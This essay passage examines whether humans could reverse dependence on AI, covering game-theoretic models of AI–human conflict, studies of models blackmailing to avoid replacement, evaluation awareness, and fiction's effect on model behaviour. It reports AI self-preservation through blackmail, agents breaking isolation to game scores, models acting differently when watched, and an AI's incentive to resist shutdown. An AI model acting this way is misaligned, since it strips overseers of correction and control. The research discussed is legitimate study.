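No moment would seem right for a revolt, because each step towards dependence is small, most are improvements by some ordinary measure, and a different person takes each one. An accountant loses her job to software that makes fewer mistakes, and a ministry stops recruiting. Nobody has betrayed anyone, and there is no Central to attack. Forster described the same process when the committee in his story abolished respirators that hardly anyone used. People can oppose a particular step, such as a new data centre, but stopping it changes little.

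### Objections

One objection draws on Paul Christiano's argument in *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption* (2019). If AI systems reliably do what their owners want, people's own systems can use any strategy that an ambitious AI might use to gain influence, so people should be able to keep roughly the share of influence they started with. For example, an accountant's AI could warn her that her vote was losing influence and tell her what to do about it.

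This reply shows that gradual disempowerment isn't inevitable even if AI does all the work. But the protection it describes is proportional to what people already own. Someone who lives on wages and has no savings starts with very little besides her labour, which loses its value. Christiano also listed many ways his assumption could fail.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argue instead that organisations take decades to adopt new technology, and that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI. If so, institutions will still need people. But supervising AI may not reduce dependence much once the supervisors can't do the job themselves. Coeckelbergh's distinction between repairing a machine and watching its dials applies to these supervisors too.

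Many readers reply that people can simply vote for higher taxes on AI and share the proceeds. In a follow-up essay, Kulveit compared this kind of answer to a shell game. People who worry about the economy trust the state to fix it, and when someone points out that the state is changing too, they trust culture or the market instead. He has a point, but it doesn't rule out the policy, because a state that still depends on its citizens could write their share into law now, while they can insist on it.

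The theory's main weakness is that it extrapolates. The traders who stopped releasing programs during an outage depended on AI, but no institution had stopped needing the traders. The change the theory describes would also be too gradual to notice, which makes it hard to tell whether it is happening.

### What would settle it

The shortest of these withdrawals lasted hours, and the longest orderly one, in Norway, lasted months. In nearly all of them people recovered or had little to recover from, which favours Butler and Herbert. But the people involved had mostly learned their work before the AI came, and had other tools to turn to. The South Korean student who has never written code alone is only one example, but she is closer to Forster's characters.

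The decisive question is whether the harm of switching off keeps growing with every year of use, as Butler's professor thought, or levels off.

Hospitals could test whether doctors who depend on AI can learn to work without it. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would work with and without AI in random order. Such a trial would be most useful if it included doctors who had trained entirely with AI and had them work without it for a year. If they reached the older doctors' unaided detection rate within that year, skill dependence would look reversible. If they never did, or if each new class of doctors took longer, Forster's story would start to look realistic.

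No trial could show whether a government still listens to people it no longer needs, though researchers could track whether states become less responsive as revenue from wage taxes shrinks. The country below sea level could run a simpler test first by handing the pumps to human crews for one dry week every summer and timing how long they take to control the water level. If they took a day the first summer and four days the tenth, parliament would know that it was running out of time to switch the machines off.

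## Who breaks trust first

Parliament's dry week works only if the computer hands over the pumps when asked. The computer might refuse if it suspects that it will never get them back, and Parliament might suspect that the computer is cooperating only until it is strong enough to refuse. Suspicions like these start the fighting in the stories of HAL and the geth, and audiences argue about who betrayed whom.

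In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. They argue that the position the law puts people and AI systems in could lead them to war, even if neither side is unusually wicked.

### The payoff table

The AI in their model is roughly as capable as people, can make long-term plans, and has goals that differ somewhat from those of the company that owns it. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40% and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the company will want to switch off or retrain the old system. The courts and police will take the company's side because the AI is its property. The AI can't pursue its goals once it is off, so it has a reason to resist.

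Salib and Goldstein call any shutdown, retraining or total control an "attack" by people, so most of the reversals in the stories would count. An attack by the AI is anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their own goals. Each side can attack or leave the other alone, and the numbers show how much each gets of what it wants:

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
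| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, people 1,000 | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | AI 3,000, people 3,000 |

If people expect the AI to attack, they get a payoff of 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by leaving it alone. If they expect it to be peaceful, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving it alone. They do better by attacking in both cases, and so does the AI. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by leaving each other alone.

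Fear only partly explains why each side attacks. In this table, people would attack even an AI they knew to be harmless. They would gain an extra 2,000 by attacking a peaceful AI, compared with an extra 1,000 by attacking a hostile one. An AI that proved its good faith would only show people that they could safely attack it. Bakst made a similar point when he said that betrayal is possible only with trust.

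The company that owns the AI also has a bad incentive, because it gets most of the benefit of a shutdown while everybody shares the risk that the AI will retaliate.

### Why neither side believes the other

The two sides could sign a contract not to attack each other, but nobody could enforce it, because there would be no courts left if the AI destroyed humanity and nobody left to sue if people destroyed the AI. Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't deter it either, because it already expects people to switch it off.

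People could promise something smaller, such as a right not to be deleted. Salib and Goldstein suppose that the AI then keeps working for people, who treat it somewhat better. The AI gets 1,500, compared with 1,000 if it fights, and people get 3,500, compared with 3,000 if they leave it alone. This keeps the peace, but oddly, people would invite an attack if they grew kinder and stopped exploiting the AI.

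The arrangement also depends on the exact numbers. If war destroys more, so that attacking a peaceful opponent brings in 3,999 instead of 5,000, people have only 3,999 to divide with the AI. The AI will fight unless it gets more than 1,000, and people would do better to leave it alone unless they keep more than 3,000. Together that is more than 4,000, so no promise of this kind can satisfy both.

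Even when a deal would benefit both sides, the AI has reason to doubt that people will keep their promise. Whatever it gains comes out of people's share, so people will always be tempted to take it back. If the AI is growing stronger, they will also be tempted to strike while they can still win. Salib and Goldstein compare this to the Peloponnesian War, which Thucydides blamed on Sparta's fear of Athens' growing power. People have just as much reason to doubt the AI, since a promise it makes while weak will be hard to enforce once it is strong. Butler's professor wanted people to act early for much the same reason, but his book would also give machines a reason to act early if they could read it.

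### Trade as a remedy

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, all of which companies already have. An AI might then invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time to spend on its own goals, and a court can enforce a bargain of that size. In their example, each trade is worth 3 to each side, far less than the 5,000 an attack is worth. But an attack happens once, while trade can continue, and after 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001.

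Each side now does best to trade if the other trades, but still does best to attack if the other attacks. Peace and war are both stable, and which one happens depends on what each side expects of the other, so trust begins to help.

The same numbers show how much trust each side needs. Suppose people think the AI will trade with probability *p*, and a lifetime of trade is worth *V* to them. Trading is then worth *pV* on average, and attacking is worth 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*), so trading is better when *p* is more than 1,000/(*V* − 4,000). The more trades people expect, the less sure they need to be that the AI will trade. They need to be about 99.9% sure if they expect 1,667 trades, more than 50% sure if they expect 2,000, and more than 20% sure if they expect 3,000.

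There is some evidence that trade has this effect between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in these studies could not copy themselves overnight, as an AI might, and did not expect to stop needing the other side.

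A serious objection is that an AI might not need people for long. Salib and Goldstein reply with the economic idea of comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in earnings, so she pays an accountant $300. People could likewise work for an AI that was better than them at everything, as long as the resource it was short of was one they don't need. An AI short of computer chips might pay people to look after its servers, but one short of energy would do better to seize the power supply and, in Salib and Goldstein's words, "let humans starve in the dark."

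This kind of peace requires the machine to depend on people. In most of the stories, only the people are dependent, and the theory of gradual disempowerment predicts that institutions will need people less and less.

Trade can also end early. Salib and Goldstein leave this out of their calculations and suggest that caring less about the future would generally just mean that more trades are needed. That is true only if the discount is slight. If every trade has a one in a thousand chance of being the last, the two sides can expect about 1,000 trades, worth 3,000, and peace is never worth more than a successful attack. An AI that expects its owner to replace it next year is in roughly this position. A right to sue anyone who destroyed it would help, but partly by stopping the owner from switching it off at will, an option people may want to keep.

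Rights could also make an AI rich enough to stop needing peace. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to these rights, including bans on an AI buying weapons and on it improving itself without human oversight. They accept that the rights might be hard to withdraw once AI systems were part of everyday life, but they expect people to unite against AI if it did something very frightening. Butler's professor thought no such moment would come. Salib and Goldstein also suggest a system that would wreck the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked, so the peace they propose relies partly on force.

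### Models that learn they will be replaced

The payoff table assumes that an AI will resist replacement. *Agentic Misalignment*, a study Anthropic published in June 2025, tested this in staged scenarios. The researchers put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at an invented firm. In the best-known scenario, the model's goal was to promote American industry, and the firm was changing direction. The model read that an executive planned to replace it at five that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

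The researchers also tested the threat of replacement separately from the conflict over goals. Many models still used blackmail when the replacement would share their goal, so the threat alone could be enough to prompt it. In a companion scenario about leaking secret documents, models that faced neither a threat nor a conflict refused to leak anything.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints a passage in which Anthropic compared such a model to "a previously-trusted coworker or employee" who turns against the company. The comparison makes the model the betrayer, though the executive had planned to replace it before it did anything. Replacing software is hardly a betrayal, but if the model is enough of a colleague to betray the firm, it seems fair to ask what the firm owed it. Anthropic added that it knew of no such case in real use.

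The scenarios also left the models few alternatives. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, describes tests in which Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means but did worse things when it had no other option. If that is right, giving a model a way to raise objections might prevent some of the harm and would take very little effort.

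The most striking evidence about models in 2026 comes from incidents outside replacement tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that during an evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

In another case, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work on a test in isolation. They found a way to communicate and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to learn how to score better. Suleyman (2026) writes in *A warning about 'model welfare'* that one agent was told to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath". That doesn't look like fear of replacement, and a promise not to delete agents won't by itself make them safe if they will sacrifice themselves for a score.

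Running the 2025 blackmail scenario on a new model would not settle much either. Anthropic published it long ago, so newer models' training data probably includes descriptions of it, along with stories about machines that resist shutdown.

### Tests that the model recognises

A model may behave differently if it thinks the situation is staged. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said the scenario was a test. The researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, so something else about the runs may explain part of the gap.

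Newer models are much more suspicious. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The model may still have dismissed the thought and carried on as usual.

Anthropic has a stricter measure, which looks at activity inside the model for signs that awareness of a test shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 43% on this measure, and three earlier models scored between 32% and 36%, according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes what the model does, or even in which direction.

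Suppose a model suspects a test in 96 out of 100 runs and behaves perfectly in all of them. In the other four it suspects nothing, and in one of those it does something harmful. Its developers would report a failure rate of 1%, but the rate when the model doesn't suspect a test would be 25%. A model that behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test could also have a 1% failure rate.

Staged tests could make models look safer than they are, but they could also make them look more dangerous. A model that recognises an obvious piece of fiction may play the villain because the plot seems to call for one.

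Both AISI and Anthropic found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The improvement may come from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being evaluated. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Reading a model's written reasoning is one way to find out what it suspects, but this method is becoming less reliable. UK AISI found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that help people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

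Staged tests may also damage trust, since each one misleads a model about its situation. A model that has learned to suspect a test nearly every time may mistake a company's sincere promise for another test.

### Promises to retired models

Anthropic has made some promises of this kind. In November 2025 it promised that, for at least as long as the company exists, it will keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily internally. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and to record any preferences they have about future models, though it hasn't committed to acting on those preferences.

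In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement. It asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and give more support to users who had grown attached to a particular model. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It wanted to keep sharing its reflections, so Anthropic gave it a blog. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi praised the company's promises for going beyond anything he had seen at other labs, but wanted it to find ways to keep old models available.

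In Salib and Goldstein's table, an AI that lets people switch it off gets nothing. If it instead valued being in storage, with some chance of returning, at 1,500, it would do better to give way than to fight for 1,000. People would still gain by switching it off, so they would do so and the AI would let them, making the reversal peaceful. Storage also costs little, so people would have little reason to break a promise to keep the AI in storage. This avoids much of Salib and Goldstein's objection to promises that come out of people's share.

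But it works only if the AI values storage that highly, and it may not. An AI that wants to discover prime numbers can't do so while it is stored on a disk. The AI also can't sue, so it could do little if the company went bankrupt or changed its mind.

### Suleyman's objection

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, thinks promises like these are dangerous. In August 2025, he worried mainly that people would come to believe in "the illusion of AIs as conscious entities" and campaign for AI rights (quoted in Willison, 2025). By September 2026, he was also arguing that such ideas would make AI harder to control.

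Suleyman criticizes Claude's constitution, a document Anthropic uses in training, which tells Claude that the company is unsure whether Claude's interests matter morally. He is convinced that AI systems feel nothing, and thinks consciousness probably arises only in living things. He expects a model trained this way to act as if people owe it freedom and protection, and doubts that anyone could control it. EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026) reports that he would oppose similar measures at Microsoft while he held his post.

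He makes a strong point about circular reasoning. If a company trains a model to express uncertainty about its moral status, that uncertainty is no evidence that the model has moral status. Likewise, if developers train a model to deny having feelings, its denial is no evidence that it lacks them. Neither company can settle the matter by asking its model.

The evidence for his claim about control is weaker. Claude Opus 4 resisted replacement in 2025, before Anthropic published the constitution he criticises, and other companies' models did the same. He uses the attack on Hugging Face as a warning, asking readers to imagine that the agents had also believed they had rights. But the agents did that damage while chasing a score, so AIs can cause such harm without believing they have rights. That belief could still make matters worse, as he fears.

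Suleyman, Salib and Goldstein all think arguments about AI feelings are a poor basis for law, and Salib and Goldstein's proposal depends only on how an AI behaves. They disagree about whether an AI with something to lose is easier to live with. Suleyman thinks that giving an AI rights teaches it to demand more, while Salib and Goldstein think an AI without rights has no reason to keep the peace.

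Researchers could test part of this by training two models on documents that differ only in whether they discuss the models' moral status. If the model trained on documents about its possible rights resisted replacement more often, that would be good evidence for Suleyman's view. If it resisted less often, perhaps because its training led it to predict fair treatment, the promises would look wiser.

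### How to tell trust from force

A model that accepts its replacement may trust the company, be unable to resist, or simply obey whoever gives the orders. To tell these apart, researchers would have to vary both the company's promise and the model's ability to resist. If trust matters, a promise should make the model more cooperative even when it could plausibly get away with refusing. The effect should shrink when the model learns that the company has broken such promises before. A model that cooperates just as readily after learning this may be safe, but trust wouldn't explain its cooperation.

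Real retirements would be better evidence than a staged version, which would run into the problem of suspicion again. Companies announce retirements in advance, and a model may go on working as an agent until the final day. A company could compare a model's conduct before and after the model learned the date, and compare models that had received a promise with those that had not.

The country below sea level could build a record in the same way. Every summer, parliament would take control of the pumps for its dry week and return them on the day it had promised. Each exchange would give both sides evidence that the other hands the pumps over when it is supposed to. But twenty good summers would not guarantee a peaceful final handover. Salib and Goldstein's argument for cooperation works only while neither side knows which round will be the last, and a computer that knows it will never get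 the pumps back has no future exchanges to preserve by cooperating.

Parliament would therefore be wise to keep a way of taking the pumps by force. The best evidence that it didn't need one would be a smooth, permanent handover that the computer could have stopped, but parliament could get that evidence only by risking that the computer would stop it.

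## Whether fiction is a guide to real AI

Nobody has ever seen a ruling computer give up power, so anyone who tries to imagine it will probably think of HAL, Colossus or the Terminator. Some people who write about AI think these stories are worse than having no guide at all.

### The case against learning from stories

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "good-story bias" in how people think about threats to human survival. People hear mostly about disasters that make good plots, so they think those disasters are more likely than dull ones. Bostrom pointed out that films hardly ever show humanity going extinct with no warning and nothing to take its place.

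A peaceful reversal makes an equally bad film. Suppose a hundred countries try to take power back from a ruling machine. In ninety of them, a committee spends six years moving the work to other systems and then switches the machine off. The other ten have a war. If novelists write about all ten wars and only one of the committees, ten of the eleven reversals their readers see will end in war, although only one in ten of the actual reversals did.

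The bias also affects who defeats the machine. Bakst disables Multivac by pulling apart one joint, Chip blows up UniComp, and Caleb orders Rehoboam to erase itself. A plot needs a hero whose actions matter, so the machine needs a weakness that one person can exploit. Engineers work hard to remove such weaknesses. A real reversal might look more like OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o, when the company announced a date and some users protested.

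Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argued against using stories as evidence in a 2007 essay, "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence". He complained that when he brought up advanced AI, people often mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots, as if somebody had observed these things. An author makes up all the events in a novel, so they are evidence only about the author. Yudkowsky thought stories could mislead even people who know they are fiction, because people base their expectations on the film and don't adjust them enough.

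A novelist also has to choose one outcome at every step, where a forecaster should keep several in mind. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a parody in which the hero's weapon is titanium with one probability and a crowbar with another. For Bakst's plan to work, Multivac must grant him an interview, accept his problem, keep working on it, miss the conversation in Denver, and let him reach the grid, and the joint must really be fatal to it. If each of these has an 80% chance and they are independent, the plan has a 26% chance of working. Readers who have just seen all six happen will probably guess much higher.

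Gizmodo's *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral* makes a similar complaint about *Europe 2031*, a scenario by eight people who describe themselves as AI researchers, think-tankers and investors. The article's author, who has published a book of hypothetical scenarios, says such writers pick an apocalyptic ending and work backwards. The team behind *AI 2027*, however, says it worked forwards. The article's author also warns that readers will take a scenario as a prediction even if the writer tells them not to, which could happen whichever way the writer worked.

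The physicist Stephen Hawking objected to portraying AI as a villain. Answering questions from the public in 2015, he said that the real risk with AI "isn't malice but competence". He argued that a very capable AI will achieve its goals, and that people will be in trouble if those goals differ from theirs. He compared people to ants in the way of a hydroelectric project, whose anthill will be flooded even though the person in charge doesn't hate ants.

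This objection works well against Radius in *R.U.R.*, who wants to be lord over people. It is weaker against many stories of reversal, because their machines aren't malicious either. Williamson's humanoids mean well, and Forster's Machine has no feelings about anyone. The computer in the country below sea level floods a farming district for much the same reason that Hawking's engineer floods the anthill.

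The AI's competence is a bigger problem for stories in which the rebels win. Multivac knows that a single joint is its weak point and still lets Bakst reach it. The kind of AI that worried Hawking would presumably have built a backup.

### Exploring without predicting

The philosopher Huw Price, who helped found a centre at Cambridge for studying threats to humanity's survival, thinks the kind of imagination science fiction writers use is likely to be extremely important for understanding the range of possible futures. Planners can't estimate the probability of something nobody has thought of.

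Ursula Le Guin said that science fiction "is not predictive; it is descriptive." Yu (2026), in *Science Fiction Predictions of AI*, agrees with her but still scores famous works on their predictions. Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* comes first, with 65 out of 100, for its account of the work of teaching, maintaining and selling AI. Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) comes fourth. In it, a computer that runs much of a lunar colony joins a revolt against the colony's human rulers. The computer becomes conscious when engineers give it enough memory, which isn't how anyone built modern AI, but it learns about humour from jokes that two people have graded, which is quite close to how modern AI is trained. Yu found no story from before 2017 that clearly describes the technique behind today's chatbots. The scores are one reader's opinion, and they measure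 how well the stories predicted the building and use of AI, not whether people could give it up.

Yudkowsky's argument does little to weaken Price's defence, because a story can reveal a possibility that people had missed, or a flaw in a plan, even though it can't show that something is likely. One way to test a claim from a story is to restate it without the characters or the ending and see whether there is still a reason to believe it.

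Some claims about dependence pass this test easily. A lock that keeps enemies away from a machine can also keep out its owners, and this is true without the story of Forbin and Colossus. Firms that refuse a useful machine can lose business to firms that accept it. People can lose a great deal by giving up a machine, even one that never fights back. The claim that people lose their skills permanently is still a hypothesis. Claims about how often revolts succeed, or how long people have before it is too late, fail the test because only the author's choices support them.

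Researchers can also turn a story into an experiment. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose simulating future technologies, assigning people to different versions of the future, and measuring what they think and do. They accept that such studies face serious threats to their validity, and suspect that this is why few experimental scientists do them.

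A study of dependence could ask volunteers to protect a simulated coast for a month with the help of a computer, with half of them also practising on hand pumps every week, and then let them all switch the computer off. If those who had practised were more willing to switch it off and had fewer floods afterwards, that would support maintaining manual skills, although all the volunteers would know that no lives were at risk.

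### What stories do to people

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed some 300 works, both fiction and non-fiction, for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They sorted what they found into four hopes, each paired with a fear, and argued that control decides which of the two people get:

| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: living much longer | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
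| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: having one's desires met | Alienation: people no longer needing each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: machines turning on people |

In stories of reversal, people usually empower the machine hoping for ease or dominance. None of the four fears quite matches the fear that people will want to get rid of a machine and find they can't manage without it.

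Cave and Dihal then worked with Kate Coughlan on *Scary Robots* (2019), a representative survey of 1,078 people in Britain. They asked about all eight ideas, and only two, an easier life and a longer one, excited people more than they worried them. A quarter of respondents thought AI meant robots. Many felt they had no influence over how AI would develop. The survey showed that people worry about the same things as science fiction writers, but not that they got these worries from fiction. For example, someone may fear becoming redundant because their employer has just bought new software.

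In *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026), 60 undergraduates in Budapest described the best and worst futures they could imagine with AI, and separately what they expected to happen. Their worst futures were vivid and often came from films. One student described a world where AI does everything and people spend their time "sitting at home all day like in WALL-E." About a third of the students sometimes just named a film and assumed the interviewer would understand. Their good futures were vague, with better healthcare and more security.

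The students usually didn't treat the films as predictions, but they thought milder versions of the same problems could be real. This is roughly how Price would want people to use stories, though Vicsek and Pinter worry that people who can't picture a good future will do little to bring one about. The students were all between 19 and 23, and none was studying science or technology, so other groups may differ.

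Experiments are better than interviews at showing what a story causes, but few exist. *The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy* (Bo, Marof and Zaremohzzabieh, 2025) searched for research on how negative portrayals of AI affect the public and reviewed only nine studies, published between 2011 and 2023. The review linked such portrayals to fear and distrust. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a Hungarian review of research up to 2025, concluded that the effect depends heavily on context.

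*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a 2024 experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a story about harm from AI. All the stories raised concern, and those about an identifiable victim raised it more than those about statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn about real AI from fiction, because a vivid story may describe something unlikely.

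Stories can also make people like machines more. *How multimodal narrative and visual representations of human-like service robots shape attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which short texts and videos about service robots reduced negative attitudes by 0.41 standard deviations. If attitudes follow a bell curve, an average person would end up with a more favourable view than about 66% of people held beforehand. Participants also felt much closer to the robots, by 0.84 standard deviations. However, the experiment used pleasant portrayals of helpful robots, which are very different from *Colossus*.

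For *Positive narrativity enhances sense of agency toward a VR avatar* (2026), Japanese researchers used a story much closer to the robot uprising. Participants heard about a golem, an artificial creature, in a village under attack by bandits. The golem protects the villagers in one version and turns on them in the other, but its strength and obedient temperament are the same in both. People who heard the protective version felt more in control when they later moved a golem's body in virtual reality. So a story lasting about a minute changed how it felt to use a machine-like body, but the experiment didn't test whether anyone would trust a real AI or want to switch it off.

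Some critics fear that stories of doom distract people from the harm AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). According to a summary by DIZH, a research initiative of Zurich's universities, more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain took part, and they remained very concerned about present problems even after reading dramatic warnings. The warnings weren't fiction, though, and a two-hour film might hold people's attention better than a short text.

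A real event may persuade people better than any scenario. *AI message testing August 2026* (Engagious, 2026) describes two rounds of focus groups on AI risk. In the first, people found warnings about future problems implausible. For the second, Engagious replaced references to Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei with an account of the attack on Hugging Face, which most participants had never heard of. Many were horrified, and future problems no longer seemed implausible. Engagious called the attack "science fiction becoming science reality". The result is only suggestive, because focus groups are small and the two rounds used different scripts.

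Claims about fiction's influence on history go well beyond this evidence. The essay *When can Fiction Change the World?* credits films about nuclear war with increasing support for the Test Ban Treaty, and argues that the brain doesn't fully separate fictional evidence from real evidence. The films may have had that effect, but people who already feared nuclear war were probably also more likely to watch them. The Terminator's influence on journalists is easier to see. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, says that every early article about the institute's work on AI risk "had a Terminator in it".

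### What stories do to models

A language model first learns by predicting huge amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. The text includes many stories about AI, so a model might learn from them how an AI is supposed to behave. If so, stories in which machines resist shutdown could make real machines more likely to resist it.

Anthropic thinks Claude's blackmail in tests came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to a company post quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. In *Teaching Claude Why*, the research behind that post, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) name science fiction as the most likely source of the model's expectations about AI. They think Claude's safety training had mostly covered ordinary chats, so when Claude was put in charge of an office inbox,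 it treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AIs usually do in such stories.

The researchers found that Claude behaved much worse when the AI in a scenario had another name. This fits their theory, but it would also happen if safety training had taught the model good behaviour only for a character called Claude. They then trained models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on fictional stories about admirable AIs. With a large set of these, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced bad behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, even though many of the stories were only about difficult conversations.

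The experiment shows that good stories can improve a model, but not that bad stories made it worse, just as aspirin relieving a headache doesn't show that a lack of aspirin caused it. Kutasov and colleagues also got excellent results without fiction, using conversations in which the model advises people on ethical dilemmas. Testing whether bad stories did the harm would require training otherwise identical models with and without them.

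Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closer to doing that. They trained small models from scratch and varied how much the models read about AI. Then they gave each one thousands of situations with two possible actions, one of which was bad. One question, based on *AI 2027*, asks an AI whether to make its successor loyal to its developers or to itself. The researchers also wrote millions of documents about AIs behaving well or badly in situations like those in some of the questions. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action:

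| What the model read | Questions like the added documents | Other questions | First set, after safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Hostile AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Hostile AI added only in the last tenth | 67% | 60% | 45% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |

The text about AI that a model is trained on affects its choices. Text about well-behaved AI had the largest effect, and most of that effect remained after the later training that teaches models to be helpful and safe. Text about hostile AI did the most harm when it came late. When it was spread throughout pretraining, the model behaved better after safety training than one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. If so, deleting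 every frightening story could be a mistake.

These results don't settle whether science fiction is to blame. The filter removed general discussion of AI as well as characters like HAL, and the added documents included research papers and news articles as well as fiction. A model that guessed at random would choose the bad action half the time, so a rate of 45% is little evidence of a firm preference for it. The models were also far smaller than today's best, and with limited resources, the researchers trained each version only once.

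Tice and colleagues tried to improve their models by adding kindly AIs to thousands of old novels and tales. One was a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These stories worked much less well than the documents about specific dangerous situations. Tice and colleagues suggest that stories spend too many words on plot and scenery, or that small models can't apply a lesson from a novel to a decision about shutdown. Anthropic's stories may have worked better because they explain the AI's reasons, or because Anthropic's models were larger.

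A science fiction writer commenting on an article in the AI newsletter Transformer offered a different explanation for bad behaviour. The writer argued that machines in novels resist shutdown for the same reason real ones might, because nearly any goal is harder to achieve after being switched off. A model trained without any stories could reach the same conclusion. Both explanations could be partly right. The model trained on very little text about AI still chose the bad action in 31% of cases, but it may have been guessing in many of them. A better test would give more capable models, trained with and without stories, a long task and then threaten to stop the work.

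### Rules from science fiction

In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) used science fiction as a source of tests and rules for robots. They had a language model list 824 works, including 95 scientific books, in which a robot or AI makes an important decision, and describe the situations from memory. The model turned these into 9,056 questions, each with several possible answers, and wrote thousands of rules to prevent the bad decisions. People then judged a small sample of 264 answers to 51 questions.

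The machines in the original works made the choice people approved of only 21.2% of the time. A modern AI model agreed with people 79.4% of the time, or 95.8% when it had a list of rules. When the researchers gave the model instructions designed to make it misbehave, it agreed with people 23.3% of the time without the rules and 92.3% with them.

The 21.2% is a fairly direct illustration of good-story bias, because few films are made about computers that make sensible decisions. The model's much higher score shows that exposure to stories about Skynet doesn't have to make it endorse Skynet's actions. But choosing a good answer from a list is easier than behaving well. Claude blackmailed a fictional executive at a time when it could probably have explained why blackmail is wrong.

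The questions are also easier than the dilemmas in the stories. The researchers counted an answer as right or wrong only when the human judges agreed, which leaves out dilemmas that divide people, such as whether Multivac should let Bakst free humanity from its rule. The model also got some plots wrong. It described Skynet as launching its missiles to preserve life on the planet, but in the film Skynet launches them to protect itself. The researchers argue that such errors don't matter for a test, since an invented dilemma can be as hard as one from an actual story.

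More troublingly, they noticed that some of the rules take conflict for granted. One rule from *R.U.R.* forbids a robot to start violence against humans "unless in immediate self-defense." A pump computer that treated being switched off as an attack could fight parliament without breaking this rule.
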